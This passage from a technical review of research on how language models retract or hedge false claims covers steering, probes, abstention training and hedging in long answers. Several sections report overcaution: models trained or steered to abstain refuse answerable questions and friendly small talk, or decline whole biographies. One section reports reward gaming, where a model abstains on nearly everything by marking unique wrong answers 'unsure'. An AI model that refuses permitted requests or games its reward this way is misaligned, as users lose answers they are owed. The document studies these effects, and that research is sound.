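Steering still worked in Llama and Qwen after the added word "is". Steering Llama towards disbelief raised its recall on WIKIDATA from 57% to 97%. Steering it towards belief lowered recall only to 32%, compared with 0.7% when the model was free to stop, so most of the earlier drop seems to have come from Llama ending its replies. In OLMo, the original steering strength acted mainly through the next token, and Yang and Jia had to raise it from 1.5 to 5 to get a clear effect after "is".

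### What later tokens read from the answer

Attention weights determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token, and value vectors hold that information. Steering towards disbelief slightly increased the attention weight from the next token to the answer, so perhaps the model retracted more because it took more information from the answer.

Yang and Jia tested this by patching, which means copying one component from a steered run into an unsteered one. They copied either the attention weights of the 48 heads that had changed most or the value vectors at the answer's last token in every layer. The table gives Llama's recall on WIKIDATA.

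| Change to the model | Recall | Recall after adding "is" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 57% |
| Attention weights from the steered run | 27% | 59% |
| Value vectors from the steered run | 54% | 98% |
| Full steering towards disbelief | 93% | 97% |

The attention weights made almost no difference. The value vectors accounted for some of the effect when Llama could stop after the name, and for all of it when the added word prevented it from stopping there. Qwen showed the same pattern after "is", where recall rose from 10% to 90% with either the value vectors or full steering.

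Steering therefore works largely by changing the information that later tokens receive from the answer. When a model writes "is" after "Hillary Clinton", it uses both the name and whatever its activations represent about how well the name fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues found something comparable in Gemma. When they corrupted the information about an answer, restoring the activations just after the answer was enough to recover the model's ability to detect errors.

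### Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers

Yang and Jia next tried to teach the models when to retract. They added "is the correct answer" to right answers and "is not the correct answer" to wrong ones, then fine-tuned each model on these examples. They trained and tested the models on different questions from the same set.

Fine-tuning raised Llama's recall on WIKIDATA from 0.26 to 0.85 and lowered its precision from 0.90 to 0.78. The model retracted 508 of the 601 wrong answers, up from 155, and 142 of the 601 right ones, up from 17.

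The value of that trade-off depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the same model answered 1,000 easier questions and got 100 wrong, and its retraction rates for wrong and right answers stayed the same. It would retract about 85 wrong answers and 213 right ones, so only 28% of its retractions would be justified.

The training also changes the task by having the model give a verdict after every answer, so it can no longer miss a retraction by stopping early. The fine-tuned model's behavior is closer to grading every answer than to occasionally flagging a mistake.

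Yang and Jia found that the original steering directions still worked after fine-tuning. Steering Llama towards disbelief made it retract every wrong answer on WIKIDATA, with a precision of 50%, and steering it towards belief reduced its recall to 28%. The original probe also gave wrong answers lower scores than before, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers widened. They conclude that fine-tuning used the existing link between belief and retraction and made the belief more accurate. A simpler possibility is that the activations now already encode the verdict the model has learned to write next, and the probe detects this.

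They also tried a method that needs no fine-tuning. They trained a second probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it classified answers as right or wrong with 82% accuracy on questions of the same kind. They then steered the model towards disbelief when the probe classified its answer as wrong, and towards belief otherwise. The next table compares this method with the others on Llama's WIKIDATA answers.

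| Method | Wrong answers retracted, of 601 | Right answers retracted, of 601 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 155 | 17 |
| Adding "is" | 345 | 73 |
| Steering every answer towards disbelief | 557 | 523 |
| Steering according to the second probe | 446 | 108 |
| Fine-tuning on WIKIDATA | 508 | 142 |
| Fine-tuning on general question answering | 314 | 158 |
| Fine-tuning on CELEBRITY | 403 | 375 |

### Transfer to other questions

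The last row of the table shows that the training could transfer poorly. After fine-tuning on CELEBRITY, Llama retracted more of its answers on WIKIDATA without becoming much better at choosing which ones to retract. It retracted 67% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, but also 62% of its right ones. Transfer from WIKIDATA to CELEBRITY worked better, with Llama retracting 34% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones.

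Models fine-tuned on the mixture of general questions separated right answers from wrong ones on WIKIDATA much better than models fine-tuned on CELEBRITY. Yang and Jia suggest that larger and more varied training data could make retraction more robust, and this comparison is some evidence that variety helps.

They also asked the fine-tuned model the original questions and let it write its own answers, with no right answers planted. On WIKIDATA, it retracted 71% of its wrong answers with a precision of 95%. Retracting every answer would have given a precision of 92%, because only 8.4% of the model's answers were right. The published rates imply that the fine-tuned model retracted about 42% of its right answers, compared with 2% before fine-tuning.

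The result on CELEBRITY was better. Recall rose from 9% to 82%, and the figures imply that the model retracted only about 6% of its right answers. But accuracy fell from 32% to 23%, possibly because Yang and Jia trained the model on whole responses, including the wrong names. Accuracy on WIKIDATA did not change.

### Belief, plausibility or persistence

Yang and Jia write that a model fails to retract a wrong answer because it "genuinely believes" that the answer is correct. Their steering experiments support the claim that the direction they found affects retraction, but do not establish what that direction represents.

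*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may respond to coherence or likelihood, so a high score might reflect how well an answer fits its context. For example, Hillary Clinton was a senator for New York, so her name fits a question about New York politicians even though she was born elsewhere. A probe that responded to this association would score the answer highly without measuring anything like a belief about her birthplace.

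The direction might also affect negative wording fairly directly. When Yang and Jia steered Llama across more layers than usual, it always wrote "nor" after the name. OLMo often wrote "Nope" when they doubled the steering strength. They chose weaker settings for the main experiments to keep the text natural, but a milder push towards words of denial could still explain some of the retractions.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, offers another interpretation. Tran trained a probe on models' first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. It also rose when the user asked the model to answer again and the model repeated its error, which happened on 79 of 80 distinct questions. The score therefore tracked the answer the model settled on, whether or not it was true.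 Results from Llama-3-8B partly supported this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in the other four models. Tran did no steering, so the result is a correlation.

If Yang and Jia's probe detects whether the model is about to keep its answer, that would explain why it predicted retraction better than it predicted correctness. "Belief" would then be a less apt name for what the probe detects, since truth would be only one influence on whether the model keeps its answer.

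The second probe used Llama's activations to predict whether its answers were correct, with 82% accuracy, even though the belief probe classified many wrong answers as true. The activations apparently contained usable evidence of Llama's errors that did not lead it to retract them, so saying only that the model believes its answer is incomplete.

### Arithmetic, longer answers and repeated training

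Nearly all of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters that answer with one person's name and do not reason first. Applying a method like steering to a longer answer would require finding each claim and separating its effects from those of earlier claims. *Features as Rewards* (2026) deals with retractions inside longer text.

Yang and Jia ran one small test outside factual questions. They collected 188 maths word problems that Llama had got wrong, and GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each solution. The researchers then steered Llama at that token and the nine before it. Steering towards disbelief led to the right final answer in 71 cases. In one problem, Llama's original solution had an interrupted download resume where it had stopped, but the steered solution correctly restarted it from the beginning.

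This is some evidence that the direction does more than make the model deny its claim, since the model had to redo the calculation. But steering towards belief also led to the right answer in 33 cases, so disturbing the activations was enough to fix some errors. The method also relied on GPT-4.1 to find the mistake.

Differences between the three models deserve little weight, because each model comes from a single training run. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the same reinforcement learning 20 times on a small Qwen model that had already learned to report failure on arithmetic puzzles. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Across the runs, the success rate ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Admitting failure at the end of a puzzle differs from retracting a name, but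 a reward for correct answers may leave both largely to chance.

A small change in the text could alter what these models did next, as with Llama and the word "is". When Feng and colleagues inserted the paragraph break that had come before failure reports in training, the models admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt incorrect did not make them any more consistent.

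## Where in an answer abstention training acts

Yang and Jia trained models to judge answers they had already given. Most training against false claims acts before the model answers, by teaching it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. A model that declines has no false claim to retract, but this training may or may not help a model retract a false claim it has already made.

### How developers build the training data

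Developers build abstention training data from the model's own mistakes. They sample the model's answers to a large set of questions, then replace the correct answer with a refusal such as "I don't know" for each question the model gets wrong. They keep the correct answer for the other questions and fine-tune the model on the result. The data depend on the model, since another model may answer some of the same questions correctly.

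R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang's group introduced in 2024, is an early method of this kind. It sorts questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered them correctly, then trains the model to answer the known ones and abstain on the unknown ones (An and Xu, 2025, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*). Some later methods sort questions without needing the correct answers, by sampling several answers to each question and treating the question as unknown if the answers differ too much in meaning.

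Reinforcement learning can replace the fine-tuning step by rewarding the model for abstaining on the right questions. Some large training recipes now include abstention. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a family of six open models, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, one of them for instruction following with abstention, and then merged their weights into a single model.

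### What the supervised loss trains

Let $K$ be the questions marked as known, $U$ the questions marked as unknown, $a_q$ the correct answer to question $q$, and $r$ the refusal. Supervised abstention training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{q \in K} \log \pi_\theta(a_q \mid q) \; - \sum_{q \in U} \log \pi_\theta(r \mid q)$$

The second sum raises the probability of the refusal given the question. If the refusal is "I don't know" and each word is one token, each of its terms splits into three:

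$$\log \pi_\theta(r \mid q) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{I} \mid q) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{don't} \mid q, \text{I}) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{know} \mid q, \text{I don't})$$

When a model is trained to answer "I don't know", most of the loss can come from the first token. Suppose that, before training, the model gives "I" a probability of 2% as the first token, "don't" 60% after "I", and "know" 95% after "I don't". The three losses are 3.91, 0.51 and 0.05, so the first token accounts for 87% of the total. The model is already likely to finish a refusal once it has started one, so it mainly has to learn when to start.

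Retraction depends on a different probability. If the model has answered a question about Lise Meitner's birthplace with "She was born in Berlin", the relevant quantity is

$$\pi_\theta(\text{That is wrong} \mid q, \text{She was born in Berlin.})$$

The loss has no term of this form. The developers saw the answer "Berlin" when they marked the question as unknown, but they left it out of the training example, so the training never covers what the model should do after writing "Berlin".

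The known questions may even make retraction less likely. Every answer in that part of the data is correct, and the reply usually ends right after a short answer, so the model gets practice in stopping there. Yang and Jia found that Llama left many wrong answers unretracted because it stopped right after the name.

### What the loss leaves open

Abstention training could still affect retraction, even though the loss has no term for it. A model computes all its probabilities with the same weights, so training that changes one probability can change others outside the loss. Suppose the model declines to answer when an internal signal indicates that it lacks a fact, and training strengthens this signal. If the signal is still active after the model has written "Berlin", the model might become more likely to express doubt there too.

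There is a precedent for this kind of generalisation. Yang and Jia built their steering direction from general question-answering data, and it still changed how often models retracted answers to quite different questions. But the loss function also allows the opposite outcome, in which abstention training makes a model less willing to question its answers. A model that has learned to decline whenever it is unsure has seen answers only where it was right, so it might treat the presence of an answer as a sign that the answer is correct.

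### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

On-policy reinforcement learning uses replies that the model has just written, including any false claims, so it can affect what the model writes after them. If reply $i$ to question $q$ has tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ and an advantage $A_i$, a measure of how much better it scored than the other replies, then the basic update follows the gradient of

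$$A_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the reply says "She was born in Berlin. That is wrong", part of this sum covers the retraction, conditioned on the question and the false claim. A positive advantage makes that retraction more likely.

However, the model has to write a retraction before training can reinforce it. In Yang and Jia's tests on celebrities' children, OLMo retracted 1.5% of its wrong answers. At that rate, a group of ten wrong replies would include at least one retraction about 14% of the time. If a refusal at the start also gets as much reward as a false claim followed by a retraction, and the model already writes refusals more often, training will mostly reinforce the refusals.

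An and Xu avoid the first problem by requiring a judgment after every answer. Their prompt tells the model to answer briefly and then mark the answer as "sure" or "unsure". They sample ten replies to each question and use another model to group the answers that mean the same thing. If an answer's group $C$ has at least $\tau = 5$ members, the reward favours "sure", and otherwise it favours "unsure":

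$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |C| \geq \tau \text{ and the mark is "sure"} \\ 1 & \text{if } |C| < \tau \text{ and the mark is "unsure"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They add a reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reply's total reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

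The table below shows ten hypothetical answers from the model to the question about Meitner's birthplace. The correctness reward is worth 1 point here, and the table leaves out the format reward because it is the same for every reply.

| Invented reply | Number of replies | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, sure | 6 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Berlin, sure | 2 | 0 | −1.75 |
| Berlin, unsure | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
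| Prague, unsure | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |

Training makes "Vienna, sure" more likely and all the wrong replies less likely. But it reduces the probability of "Berlin, sure" much more than that of "Berlin, unsure", so a model that has written "Berlin" becomes more likely to follow it with "unsure". This teaches the model to doubt its own wrong answer after writing it, which is an exception to the rule that abstention training acts only before a claim.

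The method rewards doubt about inconsistent answers, though, and these aren't always the false ones. If six of the ten replies had said Berlin, "Berlin, sure" would have earned the confidence reward and "Berlin, unsure" would not. The reward for correctness doesn't fix this, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is marked sure or unsure, so the method can teach a model to stand by an error it makes regularly.

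The mark also differs from a retraction in ordinary text because the model must give a verdict after every answer, as in Yang and Jia's fine-tuning, so it never has to decide to interrupt itself. A model that has learned to give these verdicts might not flag a doubtful claim halfway through a biography.

### Caution on new questions

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Pararel, a set of factual questions, and tested them on Pararel and three other sets. They counted "unsure" as abstention. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama answered correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.

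| Test set | Before training | R-Tuning | An and Xu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 |

After R-Tuning, the model lost few correct answers on the kind of question used in training, but most of them elsewhere. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, correct answers fell from 65.3% to 14.6%. The tendency to abstain transferred to new questions much better than the ability to choose when to abstain. A model trained to retract claims could fail in the same way, taking back more claims on new questions without getting better at picking out the false ones.

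The newer method kept many more correct answers, but its abstention score, which combines precision and recall, was less impressive. It scored 53.3 on SciQ and 72.5 on Natural Questions, while a model that marked every answer "unsure" would score 51.5 and 77.2, respectively. A model that never answers would be useless, but the comparison suggests that the trained model was only modestly selective in marking answers "unsure" on these datasets.

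The balance of rewards also mattered. When An and Xu removed the reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost every question. It could earn the confidence reward by writing a wrong answer that appeared in no other reply and marking it "unsure".

### A score before the first word

If abstention is decided at the start of a reply, the model's probabilities just before the first word should predict whether it will abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions could not be answered reliably. These concerned unsolved problems or future events, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or required a chain of facts for which the researchers had removed one of the source documents.

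They first collected 17 words that open an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know". All other tokens count as openings of an answer. The score compares the most likely token of each kind:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit, the raw value that the model turns into a probability. The token $c^*$ is the most likely opening of an answer to prompt $x$, and $a^*$ is the most likely opening of an abstention. A positive score means that the model is more likely to begin with $c^*$ than with $a^*$. In one example the score was +3.25, so $c^*$ was about 26 times as probable as $a^*$.

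The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one scored higher 81% of the time on average. Yet 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive score, ranging from 11% to 41% across the models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often have some internal evidence that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

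Two examples suggest that the 27% includes some reasonable replies. One question asks whether data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. Llama answered that they could, which counts as a failure because the dataset labels the question unanswerable. In the other example, a passage says that many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned. Ministral replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This reply corrects the false premise, but it also counts as a failure because it doesn't open like an abstention.

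### Finding the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the parts of each model that determine the score. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a unit called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. All of these components add their outputs to a running total. The score is therefore approximately a sum of their contributions $v_k$, plus a remainder $\kappa$:

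$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

The researchers gave each candidate component a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They adjusted the gates to raise the score on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the adjustment twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. They treated components that followed the pressure both times as irrelevant. The first two groups form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%).

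Components that promote commitment tended to sit in earlier layers. Even when the model eventually abstained, the running total leaned towards answering through the first 80% of the layers and dropped sharply only after that. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a late correction that often fails to overturn an early commitment. "Early" and "late" refer to layers in a single computation that happens before the model writes a word, so the correction does not retract anything the model has said.

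### What the causal tests support

Removing components from the circuit changed the models' decisions, but not always in the direction that the labels suggest.

| Components removed | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made the models answer, although it would be expected to make them abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The results in the first row are also less consistent than the averages suggest. In four of the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components produced more new abstentions than new answers, although the difference was tiny in one of the four.

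The labelling method probably explains much of this. It labels a component by whether its contribution is higher on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by whether it favours answering overall. A component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would be labelled commitment-promoting, although its only effect is to make the model abstain when it should. It would be more accurate to say that this group helps the model tell the two kinds of question apart. Removing the group reduced the models' ability to do so by 0.17, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while removing random components reduced it by 0.07.

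The effects of amplifying the components match their labels better. Amplifying the abstention-promoting group to up to three times its normal strength reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but it also raised abstention on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group had the opposite effects. At 1,000 times normal strength, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but with the abstention-promoting ones, the models still answered 26% of unanswerable questions. This difference is hard to interpret because such extreme changes take a model so far from normal operation.

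The clearest practical result came from a small classifier that used the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. It raised the accuracy of this decision from 69% to 81% and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit did no better than the original score. The circuit therefore holds useful information that the model's first word doesn't fully reflect. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, and Meitner's birthplace is well documented. The same components may not respond when a model has a fact wrong.

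### When the first word and the full reply disagree

The sign of the score matched the model's behaviour over the full reply in 97.6% of the 15,000 test replies. Nguyen and colleagues report that in most of the roughly 360 mismatches, the model began to answer and then reversed.

Even if every one of these replies were a reversal on an unanswerable question, they would be fewer than one in five of the cases where the model started to answer such a question. Backing out after the first word was therefore uncommon, but it did happen, so the first word doesn't fully determine the outcome.

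It is unclear how many of these reversals resemble retractions. A reply that begins "The passage does not say" counts as the start of an answer because "The" isn't among the 17 abstention words, but the model has not yet made a claim to retract. A reply that names a city and then withdraws it would be much more relevant. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many replies of each kind they found, and they describe what happens during writing as only partially characterised.

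They also don't say whether any of the ten models had abstention training. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, supplies the answer for the Llama 3 family, which includes two of the ten. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage in which the developers generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently and incorrectly. The score and the full reply disagreed in 3.9% of cases for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the highest rate of the ten, and in 2.6% for the one with 8 billion. These rates don't clearly show whether abstention training makes later reversals more or less common. The models differ in many other ways, and a fair comparison would need the same model with and without the training.

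### Pushing a model into a refusal

Kazei intervened at the same point in three smaller models. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-1.7B, which was asked 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused the other 147. Nearly all the refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" or a similar phrase.

A probe on the activations just before the first word of an answer could distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. When Kazei translated the probe's direction into tokens, the top ten were all forms of "as". The direction seemed to represent the opening phrase of a refusal more than ignorance in general.

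Kazei then pushed the activations along this direction once, before the first word, and let the model write the rest normally. The table shows the effect on 30 questions the model had originally answered incorrectly and 30 it had answered correctly. The size of the push is relative to the size of the activations.

| Original answer | Outcome | No push | 0.3× | 0.9× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
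| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Full reply is a refusal | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Right | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Right | Full reply gives the right answer | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing the model's activations along the direction could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third of the originally wrong answers became refusals. In most other cases the model wrote something like "As of 2023" and then answered anyway. Supplying the opening phrase without changing the activations turned about the same share into refusals. The direction therefore seems to work by selecting the first word, after which the model continues by ordinary next-token prediction.

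In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no larger than the activations turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random pushes of the same size. Much larger pushes turned as many as 87% into refusals. Llama 3.2 3B was hard to test because it already refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, leaving only 12 wrong answers to push.

If abstention training mainly strengthened such a direction, it would help little after a false claim, when the opening of the answer has already passed. Earlier research on safety refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request, likewise found that training concentrates its changes in the first few tokens. But Kazei and Nguyen et al. both measured activations before the first word, so their results show that much of the decision can be read there but can't rule out other signals that act later in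 an answer.

### Steering at every word

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found a direction with a stronger effect on full replies. They compared activations on answerable and unanswerable questions to get one direction from each of three datasets, which covered missing information, unsolvable maths problems and false premises. The three directions were only partly similar, but a single shared direction captured 55% to 67% of their combined variation.

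Adding the shared direction made three models abstain on 78% to 100% of questions from these datasets that they had previously answered. On TriviaQA, which was not used to find the direction, they abstained on 88% to 93% of such questions. Adding random directions of the same strength raised abstention to at most 13%.

Lim and colleagues' result probably differs from Kazei's one-third partly because they applied the direction at every token, while Kazei steered only once. Continued steering can keep a model from drifting back into an answer. The two studies also used different models and definitions of abstention. Lim and colleagues counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed doubt or rejected the question's premise, even if it also gave an answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, 88% of steered replies met this definition, but only 28% abstained without attempting an answer.

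Steering along the direction also made the models abstain when they had no reason to. On 50 conversational openers, it raised the abstention rate from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally gave a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?", but under steering it responded that there was no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent a general tendency to withhold a response.

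A tendency to withhold answers might not lead to retraction, because the model has already answered. The model might just stop writing, which would leave the false claim in place. If the tendency did cause retractions, the results on small talk suggest that many of the retracted claims would be true, as happened when Yang and Jia steered every answer towards disbelief.

Steering a model only after it makes a false claim would show whether the signal for declining a question can also trigger a retraction, and the test needs no training. Researchers could let the model write "She was born in Berlin", switch on the abstention direction from the next token, and count retractions. They could repeat this after the correct claim, "She was born in Vienna", to measure precision.

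### A possible trace of transfer in Llama

One of Kazei's results is more compatible with transfer than the steering tests are. Before Llama wrote the first word of an answer, a probe on its activations could predict whether the answer would be right, and did so far better than a classifier that saw only the question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe's advantage was 25 percentage points for Llama, compared with about 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. Most of the advantage for Llama remained when Kazei left out refusals, and when the probe was trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

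Kazei attributes the gap to the model family or its later training, since the larger Qwen model did little better than the smaller one. The refusal stage is one possible cause, because the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe a similar stage. If that stage strengthened a general signal of correctness, the signal might also help the model after it has answered. Consistent with this, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest retraction recall of the three models Yang and Jia tested.

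This evidence is weak because the families differ in training data and much else besides refusals, and the two results come from Llama models of different sizes. Still, it makes the question worth testing directly.

### The experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would measure how often the same model retracts false claims before and after abstention training. Nguyen and colleagues, Kazei, and Lim and colleagues studied finished models without training them to abstain. An and Xu trained models but tested only the "sure" or "unsure" mark in its fixed place after a short answer.

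The simplest test, comparing recall before and after abstention training, would be misleading. Suppose a model makes 400 errors on a set of questions and retracts 100 of them, a recall of 25%. Abstention training then makes it decline 250 of the questions it got wrong, including 90 of the 100 where it would have retracted its answer. The model now makes 150 errors and retracts 10, a recall of about 7%. Its ability to retract any given error hasn't changed, and recall fell only because the training removed the errors that were easiest to recognise.

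A better test would give every model the same errors. Researchers could use verification questions to select the original model's wrong answers, as Yang and Jia did, and add a matching set of its right answers. They would train one copy of the model to abstain and, to control for the effects of further training, another copy on the same known questions with no refusals. The original and both copies would then continue from the same answers. Because the trained copies might no longer give some of these answers themselves, the researchers should also report results on the errors each copy still makes.

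They would also need to repeat the verification questions after training, in case training had changed the models' knowledge. They would need several training runs too, since Feng and colleagues found that a model's tendency to admit failure can vary widely between runs of the same recipe.

If abstention training raised the recall of retractions and left their precision about the same, it would have given the model some ability to back out of a false claim. If recall rose but precision fell towards the rate for random retractions, the training would only have made the model more doubtful in general. No change in either would suggest that the training acts only on the opening of a reply. Researchers should run the test on biographies as well as short answers, with the false claim in the second or third sentence of the biography. The model would then have to interrupt what it is writing to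 retract the claim.

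## Flagging doubtful claims inside long answers

A model that is unsure of one fact in a biography can hedge that fact instead of refusing the whole request. Researchers have measured how often models do this and trained them to do it more. Most of this training teaches a model to avoid making a doubtful claim, which gives it little practice at withdrawing one.

### The same facts in short and long form

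*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests each fact in two ways. A long question calls for a paragraph covering a fixed list of facts, such as the genre, director, release date and running time of *The Matrix*. Each fact also has its own short question. The benchmark has 3,932 long questions about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and over 20,000 short ones. The fixed list makes it possible to compare models, because otherwise one model might hedge a fact that another never mentions.

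The researchers first asked each of ten models every short question five times. If a model never answered a question correctly, they counted the fact as unknown to it. They then asked the short and long questions again and told the models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. GPT-4o labelled each fact in the replies as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

On average, the models expressed uncertainty about only 2.3% of the facts unknown to them in long answers and 3.1% in short ones. The rate was lower in long answers for eight of the ten models and higher for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had the highest rate in long answers, at 6.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.0%.

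Yang and colleagues also measured whether a model expresses the same certainty about a fact in both forms. Llama-3-8B stated 91.8% of facts with certainty both times, but this agreement mostly reflects how rarely the model hedges. It expressed doubt about 8.2% of facts in at least one form and only 0.1% in both, so a hedge in one form barely predicted a hedge in the other.

Some of the agreement figures can't be right. According to them, Mixtral-8x7B expressed uncertainty about 22.9% of facts in short form and around 1% in long form. But in the main results, the model correctly answered 92.6% of the known facts in short form and hedged on 5.4% of the unknown ones, so it can't have hedged on more than 7.4% overall. The gap between the forms probably exists for this model but is much smaller than 22 points.

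### Training on short questions and on long answers

The same study trained two models to express uncertainty, using either short questions, long answers or a mixture of the two. It used supervised fine-tuning first, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

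| Training data | Unknown facts hedged, long / short form | Known facts right, long / short form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% / 2.4% | 82% / 89% |
| Short questions | 13.4% / 38.6% | 74% / 80% |
| Mixture | 34.2% / 38.1% | 66% / 79% |
| Long answers | 40.7% / 71.3% | 58% / 61% |

Training on the short-question data taught the model to refuse questions it could not answer reliably, so the second row shows how far ordinary abstention training carries over to paragraphs. This training raised the long-form rate from 1.1% to 13.4%, much less than training on long answers did. Even this increase may overstate the transfer, because a model that declined to write the whole paragraph could get an "uncertain" label for every fact in it. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 2.2% to 10.8%, which implies that it hedged about 5% of all facts, but in the agreement analysis, only 0.6% were hedged.

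Long-form training also had a large drawback, because Llama gave fewer right answers about facts it knew. The share of facts it handled well, either by stating known ones correctly or by hedging unknown ones, rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%.

### Replacing false claims with hedges

The long-answer training data came from a method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues had developed earlier in *LoGU* (2024). They collected a model's answers and used GPT-4o to split each one into single claims and check them against Wikipedia or search results. GPT-4o then rewrote false claims as hedges, so that a wrong birth date became "I am not sure when she was born", and joined the claims back into fluent text.

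To keep the text readable, the researchers limited hedges to a share $\alpha$ of the claims, usually 20%. If an answer had $|C_s|$ supported claims and $|C_{ns}|$ false ones, the number they turned into hedges was

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,|C_s|,\; |C_{ns}|\right)$$

Given eight true claims and six false ones, the method would turn two of the false claims into hedges and drop the other four, so it teaches the model to omit claims as well as hedge them.

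In the first stage, the model learned to imitate these edited answers. For the second stage, the researchers made bad versions, which hedged true claims and left false ones unchanged. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the edited answer to the original, and the original to the bad version.

On biographies, the share of Mistral-7B's definite claims that were true rose from 38.8% to 65.4% after training. False claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per answer, but the trained model wrote only 6.3 hedges, so it had left out most of the false claims rather than hedging them. True claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3. On LongFact, a set of questions where the model was already accurate, it lost 6.6 true claims per answer and avoided only 2.5 false ones.

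The hedges were also less selective on LongFact, where 55% of them concerned something the model got wrong when asked directly, compared with 81% in biographies.

### Removing claims and refusing whole answers

Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), removed doubtful claims from the training text instead of hedging them. Their best method sampled ten answers per prompt, split them into claims, and used a probe on the model's activations to predict which claims were true. Another model merged the remaining claims into a new answer. If none remained, the training example became a refusal.

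In Mistral-7B's biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 63.1 to 10.5, and the share of biographies refused entirely rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Removing claims at random raised the supported share to 53.4%, which is about half of the full gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from writing less or refusing more.

A model can learn to make safer claims in a new domain without refusing more often there. After training on biographies, Mistral refused only 2.5% of requests for plot summaries and no requests for medical definitions, but the share of supported claims rose from 13.6% to 59.7% for plots and from 34.6% to 53.6% for medical definitions. After training on plots, it refused 44.5% of requests for biographies.

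### Labelling doubt in the reasoning

Reasoning models can also express doubt in the reasoning they produce before the answer that users see. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents Calibration-Aware Generation, a method that trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then build its answer from the reliable steps.

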